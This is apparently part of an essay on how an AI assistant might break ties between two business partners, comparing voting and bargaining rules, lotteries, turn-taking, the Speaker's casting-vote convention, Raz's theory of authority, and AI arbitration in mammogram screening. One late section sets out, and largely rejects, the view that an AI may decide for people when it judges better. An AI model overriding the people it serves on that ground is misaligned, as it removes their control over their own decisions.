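| 3 of Rosa's | Station Road (20) | Canal Street (84) | Canal Street (7) |
| 4 of Rosa's | Station Road (25) | Canal Street (112) | Mill Street (8) |

As Piet's points grow, the sum rule shifts towards his favourite shop because his gains count for more in the total. The worst-off rule shifts away from it because his higher numbers make him look better off, so Rosa becomes the partner whom the rule protects. By the last row, each of these two rules picks the shop that the other picked at first. The Nash product rule picks Canal Street throughout, because tripling all of Piet's ratings triples every product.

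The sum rule and the worst-off rule also need different kinds of comparison. If Piet added three points to each of his ratings, making them 5, 7 and 8, the sum rule would still choose Mill Street, because it depends only on the sizes of gains and losses. The worst-off rule would switch to Canal Street, because it depends on who is better off overall. The Nash product rule's choice would not change as long as Piet's value for no agreement also went up by three.

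Many economists doubt that anyone can compare satisfaction between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons, partly by appeal to common sense. Parents make them whenever they decide which child needs the new coat more. Ng also uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If these steps are equal for everyone, one could in principle count how many separate Mill Street from Station Road for each partner. If Piet's three points covered nine steps and Rosa's five points covered five, each of his points would be worth three of hers. But nobody has a way to count these steps for a lease. Adding up two people's ratings therefore means assuming how their points compare, as Du acknowledges of the ratings in that study.

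Stretching each partner's ratings so that their favourite shop scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0 makes all three rules pick Canal Street, but this result depends on which shops are on the list. Rosa's ratings become 1, 0.4 and 0, and Piet's become 0, 0.67 and 1, so Canal Street wins under the sum rule with 1.07 against 1 for each of the others. Suppose the letting agent then adds a damp cellar that, before stretching, Rosa rates 0 and Piet rates 1. Both like it less than any of the other shops, but adding it changes the stretched ratings of those shops to 1, 0.7 and 0.5 for Rosa and 0.25, 0.75 and 1 for Piet. The totals are now 1.25, 1.45 and 1.5, so the sum rule picks Station Road. Anyone who can add an option that neither partner wants can therefore influence the choice among the others.

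### Harsanyi's case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential argument for adding up satisfaction. He measured satisfaction by the gambles people would accept. Rosa's 7 for Canal Street then means she would be equally happy with that shop or with a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Mill Street and a 60 per cent chance of Station Road, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's choices among gambles are consistent in this way, and that the group's choices should be too. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two prospects, the group must be indifferent too. From these assumptions he derived that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' ratings.

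A coin toss shows why the other two rules fail. Suppose one option is worth 5 to each partner, and the other is a toss that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each partner expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too. The sum rule ranks the options equally because the total is always 10. The other two rules rank the safe option strictly higher, because its product is 25 and its lower rating is 5, while both figures are 0 however the coin lands.

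One can reject the assumption that produces this result. The toss is certain to leave someone with nothing, and a group might reasonably care about that even if no member minds the risk. This seems a fair objection, but it means the group will sometimes turn down a slightly more generous gamble that all its members would be happy to take.

Even if one accepts every assumption, the theorem does not determine the weights. Gambles show how Rosa's ratings compare with one another, but not how her points compare with Piet's. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that the weights might have an objective basis or might rest on value judgements, depending on how much one knows about the people concerned. In the bakery, the theorem is compatible with all three shops, because the weighted sum picks Mill Street if each of Piet's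 points counts for less than 1.5 of Rosa's, Canal Street if it counts for between 1.5 and 2, and Station Road if it counts for more than 2.

### Nash's case for multiplying

The mathematician John Nash wanted a bargaining solution that would not need such weights, and in 1950 he set out four conditions for it. The parties should not settle on one outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally. Changing the unit or the zero point of one person's ratings should make no difference. Removing an outcome the parties did not choose should not change their choice. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions.

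His proof assumes that the parties can also agree on a lottery between outcomes. This doesn't change the result for the bakery, because no lottery among the three shops has a higher product than Canal Street.

The condition about units explains why Canal Street kept winning as Piet's points grew. The rule still depends on an outside assumption, though, because somebody has to say what failing to agree is worth to each person. Suppose Piet's sister has offered him a job, so that failing to agree is worth 3 to him and still 0 to Rosa. Piet would rather take the job than work on Mill Street, so that shop drops out. Canal Street now gives Rosa a gain of 7 and Piet a gain of 1, for a product of 7. Station Road gives them gains of 5 and 2, for a product of 10, so Piet's favourite now wins.

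This makes sense as a prediction of how two people will bargain, because Piet now loses less by walking away. It is less convincing as a reason why he deserves the shop he wants. Rawls objected that giving people shares in proportion to their power to threaten is not a conception of justice, and it is not obvious why a job offer from Piet's sister should change which shop the partners choose. The sum rule has the opposite weakness, because it still chooses Mill Street even though Piet would now rather leave the business. If the partners first rule out any shop that is worse for either of them than no agreement, the sum rule picks Canal Street.

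### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers rules that combine each person's ranking of at least three options into one ranking for the group. As *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (2019) states it, such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, if it meets two conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. Second, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This result is narrower than the claim, often made, that Arrow proved fair voting to be impossible.

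In practice, designers usually give up independence, and different methods give it up in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues describe a case with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each pick a different winner. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs picks B. It starts from the majority's choice between each pair of options, and where those choices form a cycle, it drops the one with the narrowest margin.

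A rule without independence lets whoever writes the list of options influence the result. Suppose Rosa adds a fourth option, the Mill Street shop without its parking space, and both partners rank it just below the same shop with parking. The Borda count now awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Mill Street with parking gets 4 points and Canal Street and Station Road get 3 each, so Rosa has broken the tie in her own favour by adding an option that neither partner ranks first. Near-duplicates are rare among shops but common among the answers a chatbot might give, and Halpern and colleagues report that the standard reward model shares the Borda count's weakness. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but somebody has to decide which answers are similar enough to count.

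Rosa and Piet are stuck because treating the partners alike and the shops alike produces a tie. Arrow's theorem does not explain this tie, which arises even with two shops, where majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem also does not rule out the sum rule or the worst-off rule, because these use ratings instead of rankings. Each compares two shops using only the ratings of those two. But ratings help only if one can compare them between people. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without such comparisons, Arrow's result holds for ratings too. The Nash product rule avoids this problem by measuring every shop against a fixed outside point, the value of no agreement.

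### When choosing the rule means choosing the shop

The main objection to this view is that choosing the rule can decide the outcome, and publishing the formula does not answer it. Once Rosa has seen the first table, she will probably come to believe sincerely in maximizing total satisfaction, and Piet in protecting the less satisfied partner. They will still be deadlocked, on the same sides as before. If they ask the assistant to choose the rule, its choice will determine the shop, but it will look more impartial than if it had named the shop directly. Different language models also choose different rules when they aren't given one.

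The law does little to settle which rule to choose. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in other people's interests. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a fiduciary who serves several people must be impartial, but this means only that self-interest and favouritism must not influence how the fiduciary balances their interests. It does not require equal treatment, and company directors may change the weight they give to different groups of shareholders as circumstances change. An impartial trustee could therefore defend any of the three rules. Benthall and Shekman treat the choice between them as an ethical decision that the designer has to make.

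Defenders reply that the partners can choose the rule before they know the options. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point to company bylaws, which directors can accept in advance as a plan for handling disputes, even though they would never agree on the disputes themselves. When Rosa and Piet open the bakery, neither knows who will care more about which question. If each is equally likely to be in either position, a choice like Mill Street gives them an average of 6 points, one like Canal Street 5.5 and one like Station Road 5. Both then have a reason to adopt the sum rule, and Piet cannot later say it was designed to beat him. A more cautious pair might adopt the worst-off rule, because it would not have left either of them with only 2 points.

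This is a good reply, but real partners know more than it assumes. Piet may not know which shops will come up in five years, but he knows that he rarely gives anything above a five, while Rosa hands out tens. He can therefore predict that the sum rule will usually favour her, whatever the question. The partners would have to agree on how to compare their ratings when they agree on the rule. They could, for example, give each partner the same number of points to spread over a year's decisions, though this treats their interests as equally strong over the year, which may also be wrong.

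The reply also does not help partners who are already deadlocked without such a clause. On the strict version of the view, the assistant should refuse to name a shop for them. It could still show them which shop each rule would select and ask whether they can agree on a rule, but it would have no authority to go further.

### A rule for picking the rule

Perhaps a procedure could choose the rule, so that neither the partners nor the assistant would have to. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops one, partly to stop a powerful person from changing the rules for their own benefit. It cites studies in which voters preferred whichever voting method helped their own candidate.

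The method, Aggregation by Consistency, starts from a list of acceptable rules. It randomly divides the voters into two groups and applies each rule to each group. It then counts how many pairs of options the two resulting rankings put in opposite orders, with half a point for a tie. It repeats this for many random divisions and picks the rule with the least disagreement on average. The reasoning is that a good rule should give much the same answer for similar sets of people.

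Berker and colleagues tried this on 119 proposals for telescope time, each scored by at least six reviewers. They measured disagreement between rankings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Disagreement was 0.364 for the ordinary average, which corresponds to the sum rule, and 0.369 for the geometric mean, which corresponds to the Nash product rule with a no-agreement value of zero. Ranking proposals by their lowest score, as the worst-off rule does, was the least consistent method they tried, at 0.444. This is to be expected, because one harsh reviewer can pull down a proposal's rank in one group and be absent from the other.

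They also looked at 25 local elections in the United States that had used instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule showed no disagreement, but it was not always the same rule. In some elections, instant runoff was the least consistent of the rules they tested.

Under this method, a voter who moves an option up their ranking can cause it to finish lower, because the changed ballots may lead the method to pick a different rule. Berker and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can fully prevent this if it treats voters alike and responds symmetrically when everyone's ranking is reversed. Voters can read the procedure beforehand, but they learn which rule it picks only after they have voted, so they know less in advance than they would under a fixed, published rule.

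The method cannot choose between the rules for Rosa and Piet. The only useful way to divide two people is to put one in each group. With one person in a group, the sum, the product and the lowest of the ratings for an option all equal that person's rating. Each rule therefore produces Rosa's order from one group and Piet's from the other, so all three give completely conflicting results across the two groups. Berker and colleagues suggest settling ties between rules by a fixed order of priority, but somebody would have to choose that order.

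An evenly split association with two hundred members could benefit more from consistency, but even there it matters most when the voters are all judging the same thing, such as the quality of a proposal. When they are divided by their interests, a rule could favour the same faction every time and still score very well on consistency.

### What else has to be in writing

The result of a fixed formula depends on the numbers entered into it. People tend to explain what they want in words, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn such comments into ratings. This would bring back much of the judgement that the view was meant to remove. If Piet writes that Mill Street "would be hard" and the assistant records a 3 instead of a 2, the Nash product for Mill Street rises from 20 to 30 and Rosa gets her shop. If it records Rosa's opinion of Canal Street as a 6 instead of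 a 7, the product there falls to 24 and Station Road wins with 25. The partners would do better to enter the numbers themselves, although a published formula also shows them how to exaggerate. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no reasonable voting rule can entirely remove the temptation to do so.

They also have to settle whose ratings count. Suppose the employee who lives round the corner from Mill Street rates the three shops 9, 5 and 3. If the partners count her ratings, the choice switches to Mill Street under the Nash product rule and to Canal Street under the worst-off rule. The written rule would therefore have to specify who may give ratings, who can add options to the list, and what happens if there is no agreement.

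Even a complete rule can fail to produce a winner. If Rosa rates two shops 10 and 2 and Piet rates them 2 and 10, the shops tie whether the rule compares their sums, products or lower ratings. May's argument about votes applies here too, since swapping the shops' names has the same effect as swapping the partners'. The rule therefore needs a tiebreaker, usually a coin toss or taking turns, and the partners may wonder why they didn't use that method from the start.

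## The view that chance, turns or the status quo should settle it

Rosa and Piet have voted, their votes count equally, and neither has persuaded the other. Some people conclude that there is nothing left for anyone to judge, so the partners should draw lots, take turns or leave things as they are. They see no more reason to let a clever AI assistant pick the shop than to let a clever neighbour do it.

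### Equal claims, equal chances

The philosopher John Broome has the best-known account of why a lottery can be fair, which he first gave in *Selecting people randomly* (1984). Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* lays out the theory step by step. Someone has a claim to a good when others owe it to them, for example because of a need, a right or a debt of gratitude. Fairness means treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug, the perfectly fair course is to give it to neither, but that would waste the drug. A lottery is second best. Only one patient gets the dose, but both get the same chance of it, which is fairer than simply handing it to one of them.

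The assumptions behind Harsanyi's argument for adding up satisfaction imply that, if treating either patient would do the same good, a coin toss is exactly as good as picking one outright. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it is fair, and Broome's theory explains why.

Rosa's wish for a shop on Mill Street is not obviously a claim, because nobody owes her one, but the partnership agreement entitles her to an equal say. When the partners' equal votes cancel out, an equal chance is a reasonable substitute, but only if each partner's claim rests entirely on their vote. If Rosa's bad knee gives her a stronger claim to the shop near her home, a fair coin toss gives her too small a chance, and somebody has to judge how bad the knee is.

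Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for holding that fairness does not itself require anyone to get what they have a claim to. On Broome's account, signing neither lease would be perfectly fair to both partners. Piller replies that people should satisfy claims, but for reasons other than fairness. He gives the example of children who would rather miss a Sunday outing than see a sibling win the draw for where to go, and thinks their complaint about unfairness is valid. The dispute matters little to Rosa and Piet, who both want a shop and so have a good reason to accept some unfairness.

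The philosopher John Taurek took equal chances much further in a 1977 essay, *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and said he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees that the coin is the fair method but would save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. A committee split five against five can toss a coin without taking a side in this argument, since neither group is larger.

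### Drawing one ballot from a hat

Another kind of lottery is random dictatorship, in which everyone writes down a favourite, somebody draws one ballot, and the favourite on it wins. For Rosa and Piet this is the same as tossing a coin, but the two methods differ when there are more than two options. Suppose four members of a committee want to meet in Lyon, four in Turin and two in Geneva. A coin toss between the two leading cities gives Lyon and Turin a 50 per cent chance each and Geneva none. Drawing a ballot gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent, so each city's chance matches its share of the votes.

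Saunders has argued that a country could choose its laws by drawing one vote at random and still be democratic, because every voter would have the same chance of deciding. But if a group of ten used this method for every decision, a lone dissenter would overrule the other nine a tenth of the time. Most groups would probably accept it only as a tie-breaker.

The main attraction of drawing a ballot from a hat is that nobody can gain by lying. If Piet's ballot is drawn, his first choice wins, so writing down anything else can only hurt him. If Rosa's is drawn, it makes no difference what he wrote. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) proves that few other methods have this property. If a method uses voters' rankings to give each option a probability of winning, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, it must amount to a lottery among simpler methods. In each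 of these, either only one voter's ballot matters or only two fixed options can win. If there are also at least three options, and the method never picks one that everybody ranks below the same alternative, it must draw one voter at random and select that voter's first choice, though the voters need not have equal chances of being drawn.

Gibbard called such lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide, and the choice among the three shops illustrates one defect. Rosa rates Mill Street 10 and Piet rates it 2, while both rate Station Road 5, so a draw between the two gives Rosa an average of 7.5 points and Piet 3.5. If Rosa rated Canal Street 8 instead of 7, both partners would prefer it to the draw, since Piet rates it 4. But the draw can never pick Canal Street, because neither partner ranks it first. The assistant could first ask whether both would accept a compromise,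 but that would again give each partner a reason to lie. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, the only method that never rewards lying and never misses an improvement of this kind is one in which the same person always decides.

### Fair, but not a reason

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, raised a more basic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). If people wanted only fairness when making decisions, they could toss a coin instead of voting. No one can influence a coin toss, so everyone has equal influence. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so people must also want decisions to depend on reasons.

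Rosa and Piet can answer that they argued for three evenings and voted before anyone mentioned a coin. That is a fair answer when they disagree about what they want, because once each has said so, there may be no further reason to find. It is a weaker answer when they disagree about a fact. If they are equally good at guessing how many people walk down Station Road, each is as likely to be right as the other, so a coin would do as well as either of them, but counting for a morning would do better. Equal votes don't mean that the reasons are equal, and Estlund's objection applies to anyone who tosses the coin before checking what they could have checked.

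Most people seem to share his worry. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, 119 students read about two people critically injured in a car crash and a hospital with one free place in intensive care. One was a 69-year-old woman who was not at fault, and the other was a 32-year-old man who was at fault but had longer to live. Some students judged which argument was stronger, and the rest chose what to do, with a coin toss as one option. Keren and Teigen then asked separate groups the same two questions about other decisions.

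| Decision | Participants | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last place in intensive care | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| One kidney for two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

The gap between judging and choosing was statistically significant only for the two medical decisions. A decision about a lease probably falls somewhere between the decisions about the kidney and the article, though these students were not asked about property.

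The coin remained unpopular when people were asked which solution was fairest. In a second experiment with the intensive care story, 76 per cent found the arguments equally fair, but only 36 per cent of those choosing picked the coin. Yet when Keren and Teigen told people that the doctors would use one of four random methods, more of them ranked the coin fairest than any other method. Wording also mattered a lot. Only 30 per cent would "toss a coin" for the intensive care place, but 67 per cent would "use a random device" and 78 per cent would give both patients "an equal chance". People seem to like the principle of an equal chance but dislike watching somebody carry it out.

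Football shows how people get around their dislike of deciding by chance. Italy won its semi-final of the 1968 European Championship on a coin toss, which was so unpopular that penalty kicks later replaced the coin. Keren and Teigen regard penalties as mostly luck that looks like skill. An AI assistant that wrote a page of reasons for an arbitrary pick would offer the same comfort, but tossing a coin would be more honest.

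The last experiment also supports using a coin. In it, 81 people rated how acceptable a toss would be for the kidney, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.7 when the doctor knew neither patient and 5.5 when one of them was the doctor's distant relative. People found a toss more acceptable when they had reason to distrust the person deciding. Rosa and Piet cannot tell whether their assistant favours one of them, so they may have a similar reason to distrust it, although the experiment did not involve machines.

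### Ten deadlocks and two bakers

Tossing a fair coin can still leave one partner worse off over the years. If Rosa and Piet toss for each of ten deadlocks, they get five wins each only about a quarter of the time, and about a third of the time one of them wins seven or more. If they alternate, each wins five, and they need a coin only to decide who goes first.

Researchers study the general problem as perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020. The group makes each decision knowing how earlier ones went but not what will come up later. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) describes one of Lackner's rules, which weights each person's vote by 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of past decisions that went their way. Suppose eight friends eat out every week, and five always want pizza and three curry. A simple majority would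 choose pizza every week. Under Lackner's rule, they would have pizza five weeks in every eight and curry the other three. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) turns the same idea into a general standard, under which a given percentage of the voters should control that percentage of the decisions.

Rosa and Piet both start with a weight of 1, so their first deadlock is still a tie and they need a coin. If Rosa wins, her weight falls to 1/2 and Piet wins the second. Both now have a weight of 1/2, so they need the coin again for the third. After ten deadlocks each has won five, and neither can have lost more than two in a row. Plain alternation would also give each of them five wins, with fewer tosses.

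Always siding with whoever has lost most often can work badly in a larger group. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that when a group has as many members as decisions, this rule can leave somebody disappointed about half the time, even if no two members clash more than once. They get a better guarantee from a rule that raises a person's weight by a small fixed percentage after each loss, then picks the option that adds least to the total weight. Neither rule can do much for two people who always disagree, since one of them must lose at least half the time.

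All these methods count decisions, and decisions are not equally important. If nine of the ten deadlocks are about flour and napkins and the tenth is about a ten-year lease, five wins each may be very unequal. The partners can also manipulate the count. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) lists as a desirable property of a rule that unanimous decisions should not affect later ones. Under such a rule, if both bakers want the same oven, neither uses up a turn. But if the next turn is Rosa's and Piet knows that the lease is coming up, he can pretend to object to the oven so that she uses her turn on it and he gets to decide the lease.

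Voting credits deal with some of this. Each partner gets ten votes to spread over the ten deadlocks as they arise, and a coin settles ties. Rosa cares most about the lease, so she puts six votes on it and one on each of four other questions. Piet puts one on everything. Rosa gets the lease, Piet wins five questions outright, and they toss for the remaining four. On average he wins seven of the ten and she wins three, including the one she wanted most. Both may be happy with that. But if the lease matters most to both of them, both will put all ten votes on it, and the coin will have to settle it. Partners who open one bakery and sign one lease may never have another decision as important to trade against it.

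### Speaker Denison's rule

The Speaker of the British House of Commons normally does not vote, but must break ties. In 1867, members tied 108 to 108 on a motion to open the endowments of Trinity College Dublin to people of every religion. Speaker John Evelyn Denison voted no. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he said that the principle was important and should have a majority of the House behind it, not merely the casting vote of its presiding officer.

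Later Speakers made this a convention. Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote* summarises their practice as voting for further discussion where possible and otherwise letting no decision pass without a majority. John Bercow applied it in April 2019, when the House split 310 to 310 over holding another round of votes on alternatives for Brexit. He voted no, and Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House Debate* (2019) records his explanation that a Speaker should not supply a majority that the members have failed to produce. He added that he would probably have voted differently at a bill's second reading, because a yes there only sends the bill on for more debate.

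The convention spares the Speaker from judging the merits, but it favors the existing arrangement, because change needs more than half the votes. In 1867 this helped the established Church, whose members kept the endowments. In 2019 it gave the government a victory, as City A.M.'s *Speaker John Bercow delivers casting vote in historic tie* reported. People also said the Speaker had given the government a victory in July 1974, with two casting votes on amendments to a bill. The Speaker replied, in Hansard (1974), that he had voted for the bill as it stood and would have opposed the government's own amendments in the same way. That clears him of taking sides, but whoever shaped the existing arrangement still has an advantage in every tie.

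This is easier to defend in a legislature, because the losers can bring the question back and try to find one more vote. Rosa and Piet have no third member to win over. If they already rent on Mill Street and the landlord will renew, the rule lets Rosa win every time they disagree about moving. If both leases are new, the status quo is no shop at all. The landlords' deadline on Friday rules out further discussion, so anyone following Denison would let both leases go. The rule suits decisions that can wait and cases where both sides could live with the existing arrangement.

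### Work for a careful clerk

An AI system could still help people who hold this view if it did only what a careful clerk would do. It could first check that the tie is real. The Commons tie before Bercow's was in 1993, and Speaker Betty Boothroyd broke it with a casting vote. The MP Mike Gapes recalled in Parallel Parliament (2019) that the government was found the next day to have won by one vote, so there had been no tie. In the Australian parliament in 2000, members complained that the bells calling them to a tied vote had rung for one minute instead of four. The Speaker put the question again instead of breaking the tie. An assistant could confirm that everyone entitled to vote had done so, that it had recorded their votes correctly, and that nobody had changed their mind since. Anyone could repeat these checks. Deciding whether the two shops are equally good would go beyond a clerk's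 work, because it requires the judgement the partners wanted to avoid.

A record of turns is also easy to keep, though partners can easily dispute it. Piet may remember giving way on the oven, while Rosa remembers that he never really minded. The assistant could log each deadlock when it happens, including who won and how many credits each partner spent, and show them both the same list.

Randomness needs more care, since nobody can check a chatbot that just writes "heads". Language models are also poor at picking at random unless they run a separate program to do it. Two people in the same room don't need a program. Each secretly writes down a whole number, they turn the papers over together, and an odd total means Mill Street. If either partner is equally likely to write an odd or an even number, each option has a 50% chance whatever the other partner writes. When people are apart, the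 assistant can collect both numbers in encrypted form before either partner sees the other's. A large association could name a public source of random numbers in advance, such as a future lottery draw, and publish how it will use the result to pick a winner.

But an assistant that has read all the partners' post may know something that bears on the choice. Suppose it has seen a letter suggesting that the landlord on Station Road is close to bankruptcy. It should surely tell both partners before the draw, and the news may end the deadlock. If Piet dismisses the news and the vote is still tied, the draw gives the risky lease the same chance as the safe one.

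## The view that the AI may decide where it judges better

Some people think that an AI system can have the right to decide when it judges better than the people it serves. If the assistant has good evidence that the landlord on Station Road is nearly bankrupt, and Piet won't believe it, a coin toss is a poor way to choose a lease. They would let the assistant rule out Station Road by itself, because it is more likely than either partner to be right about the landlord's finances.

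The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the idea its best-known form, which he called the service conception of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he starts from two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the decision on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they promised each other (the dependence thesis). The ruling then replaces those reasons, so the two people should do what it requires and stop asking who had the better case (the pre-emption thesis).

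There is a simple argument for asking this much of the loser. Suppose the assistant gets eight out of ten questions about premises right and Piet gets six. If Piet obeys only when he agrees, he is always acting on his own judgement and will still be right only six times. To gain from the assistant's better judgement, he has to obey sometimes when he thinks the assistant is wrong.

Raz's test for whether a ruling binds someone is the normal justification thesis, which says that an authority is legitimate if the people under it would better follow the reasons that apply to them by trying to obey its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He added an independence condition, which limits this to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Piet may be a poor judge of whom to marry, but a matchmaking service with an excellent record still could not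 bind him. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) gives the milder example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who has no interest in slides loses nothing by leaving the question to the board. If making that decision herself were an important part of how a member ran her life, the board might lack authority over her on it.

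In Raz's example, both people have agreed to obey the arbitrator, but his theory hardly needs their agreement. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thought consent could at most make the difference for an authority that already nearly met the other conditions. An assistant that judges premises better than Piet could therefore have authority over him even if he had never asked it anything. Anyone who holds the consent view would reject this.

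### Whether Piet has to know

Suppose the assistant predicted shops' takings better than their owners did in a thousand tests run by its developer, but Piet has never heard of the tests. Raz's writings give conflicting answers on whether the assistant has authority over Piet. In 2006 Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", because people who cannot tell which body is legitimate will follow the right one only by luck. They must be able to find out through an inquiry that suits the importance of the matter. But elsewhere Raz defended a government's authority over citizens who will never accept it, and gave Nazis and religious extremists as examples.

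Kirby argues that Raz has to choose whether an authority binds only people who have good grounds to believe in it. If it does, obeying it is a way of using their own judgement, as Raz wanted to say, but a government has no authority over citizens who, after honest inquiry, still think it is wrong about how people should live. If no such belief is necessary, the government keeps its authority over those citizens, but they are no longer relying on their own judgement when they obey.

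For a tie-breaker, the version that requires grounds for belief seems clearly better. Without that requirement, Rosa could announce that the assistant's decision binds Piet, and Piet could announce that the decision of his cousin, a retired estate agent, binds Rosa. One of them might be right, but they would still be deadlocked. Hobbes made a similar point about people who appeal to right reason but mean their own.

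Even a good record may not give Piet the belief that Raz requires. Placani points out that it may only give him a reason to act as if the assistant had authority, because doing so improves his chances. That may be enough to get the lease signed, but it would not show that Piet had a duty to sign.

Other critics deny that better judgement is enough to give someone authority. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, argues that the normal justification thesis fails both as a reason for individuals to accept an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, examines a counterexample from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which someone would manage their money better by following a financial expert's instructions. They would be unwise to ignore her, but that doesn't give her a right to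 order them to do anything. *The Role of Authority* adds that being able to do an authority's job is not enough to have the authority. Chefs, teachers and parents have their authority because of the practices they belong to, and one has to justify those practices first.

These objections seem right about the power to bind. The assistant's accuracy gives Piet a good, perhaps decisive, reason to listen to it, but doesn't entitle it to sign for him. The argument from accuracy is stronger when the partners have already agreed to use a tie-breaker and are choosing between candidates, because accuracy is then an obvious thing to look for if they can measure it.

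### When two radiologists disagree

Breast screening is a good place to look for such measurements. In many programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree about recalling her for more tests, another radiologist or a small group decides, which the profession also calls arbitration. The two radiologists disagree about what is true (a fact split), and a biopsy or a couple of years of follow-up usually shows who was right.

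The disagreements matter. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, at two Norwegian centres, 23 per cent of the cancers found by screening were spotted by only one of the two radiologists. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7 per cent of cancers, while two readers with arbitration caught 73.9 per cent and cleared almost exactly the same share of healthy women.

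*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* comes closest to a trial of an AI arbitrator. It covers 2,257 examinations from 2011 to 2013 that had all ended in a recall after double reading with arbitration. An AI system gave each suspicious area a score from 0 to 95 for how likely it was to be cancer. If doctors had cancelled the recalls that scored below 1, they would have avoided 30.1 per cent of the false alarms, sparing about 600 women an unnecessary recall. But the share of cancers caught would have fallen from 96.7 to 91.1 per cent, which means doctors would have missed about 17 more cancers.

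Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms somebody decides are as bad as one missed cancer, which a biopsy can't settle. A different cutoff would also change the trade-off between the two. The result needs caution for another reason: the sample included only women whom the arbitrators had recalled, so the AI system could cancel a recall but could not find a cancer that the arbitrators had dismissed.

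*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested an AI system in a different role, as a replacement for the second reader. The study used images from 50,000 women at two centres of Britain's National Health Service, with long-term follow-up, and 22 human readers arbitrated 8,732 cases as they normally would. Screening with the AI system was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5 per cent, both at catching cancers and at clearing healthy women, and it saved work. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI system's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

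This is a problem for both the pre-emption thesis and its critics. If the arbitrators had always deferred to the AI system, they would have recalled more healthy women. But by using their own judgement, they dismissed some correct warnings, and they evidently couldn't tell which ones were correct. The study calls for AI tools that give better explanations, which might help arbitrators recognise correct warnings.

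### Accuracy on the disputed cases

Much of the best evidence for AI in screening concerns accuracy across all cases. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. The recall rate was 2.2 per cent with AI support and 2.0 per cent without it, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. In a second Swedish study, of 58,344 women, one radiologist with an AI system found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

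These are good results, but they don't show that the AI system should settle disagreements. Suppose two radiologists disagree about 33 women in every 1,000. An AI system that was wrong about all 33 and right about the other 967 would have an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. A colleague who got 20 of the 33 right would be a much better tie-breaker, however many mistakes she made on the other 967, because she would only be asked about the 33.

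The true figures are surely less extreme, and they could favour the AI system. It might do especially well where people disagree if it makes different mistakes from them, or no better than a coin toss if it has learned from the same images and has trouble with the same ones. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these possibilities, so one has to test the system on the disputed cases alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) still described real data on disagreements between AI systems and human readers as scarce.

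Simulations are a poor substitute, because nobody knows what the arbitrator would have decided. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* replayed 275,900 past cases with an AI system as the second reader. If the AI system would have recalled a woman whom both original readers had cleared, there was no arbitration on record, so the simulation kept the readers' decision and could not credit the AI system with finding a cancer they had both missed. The simulation also showed that an accurate reader can increase disagreement, since the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3 per cent to as much as 12.3 per cent.

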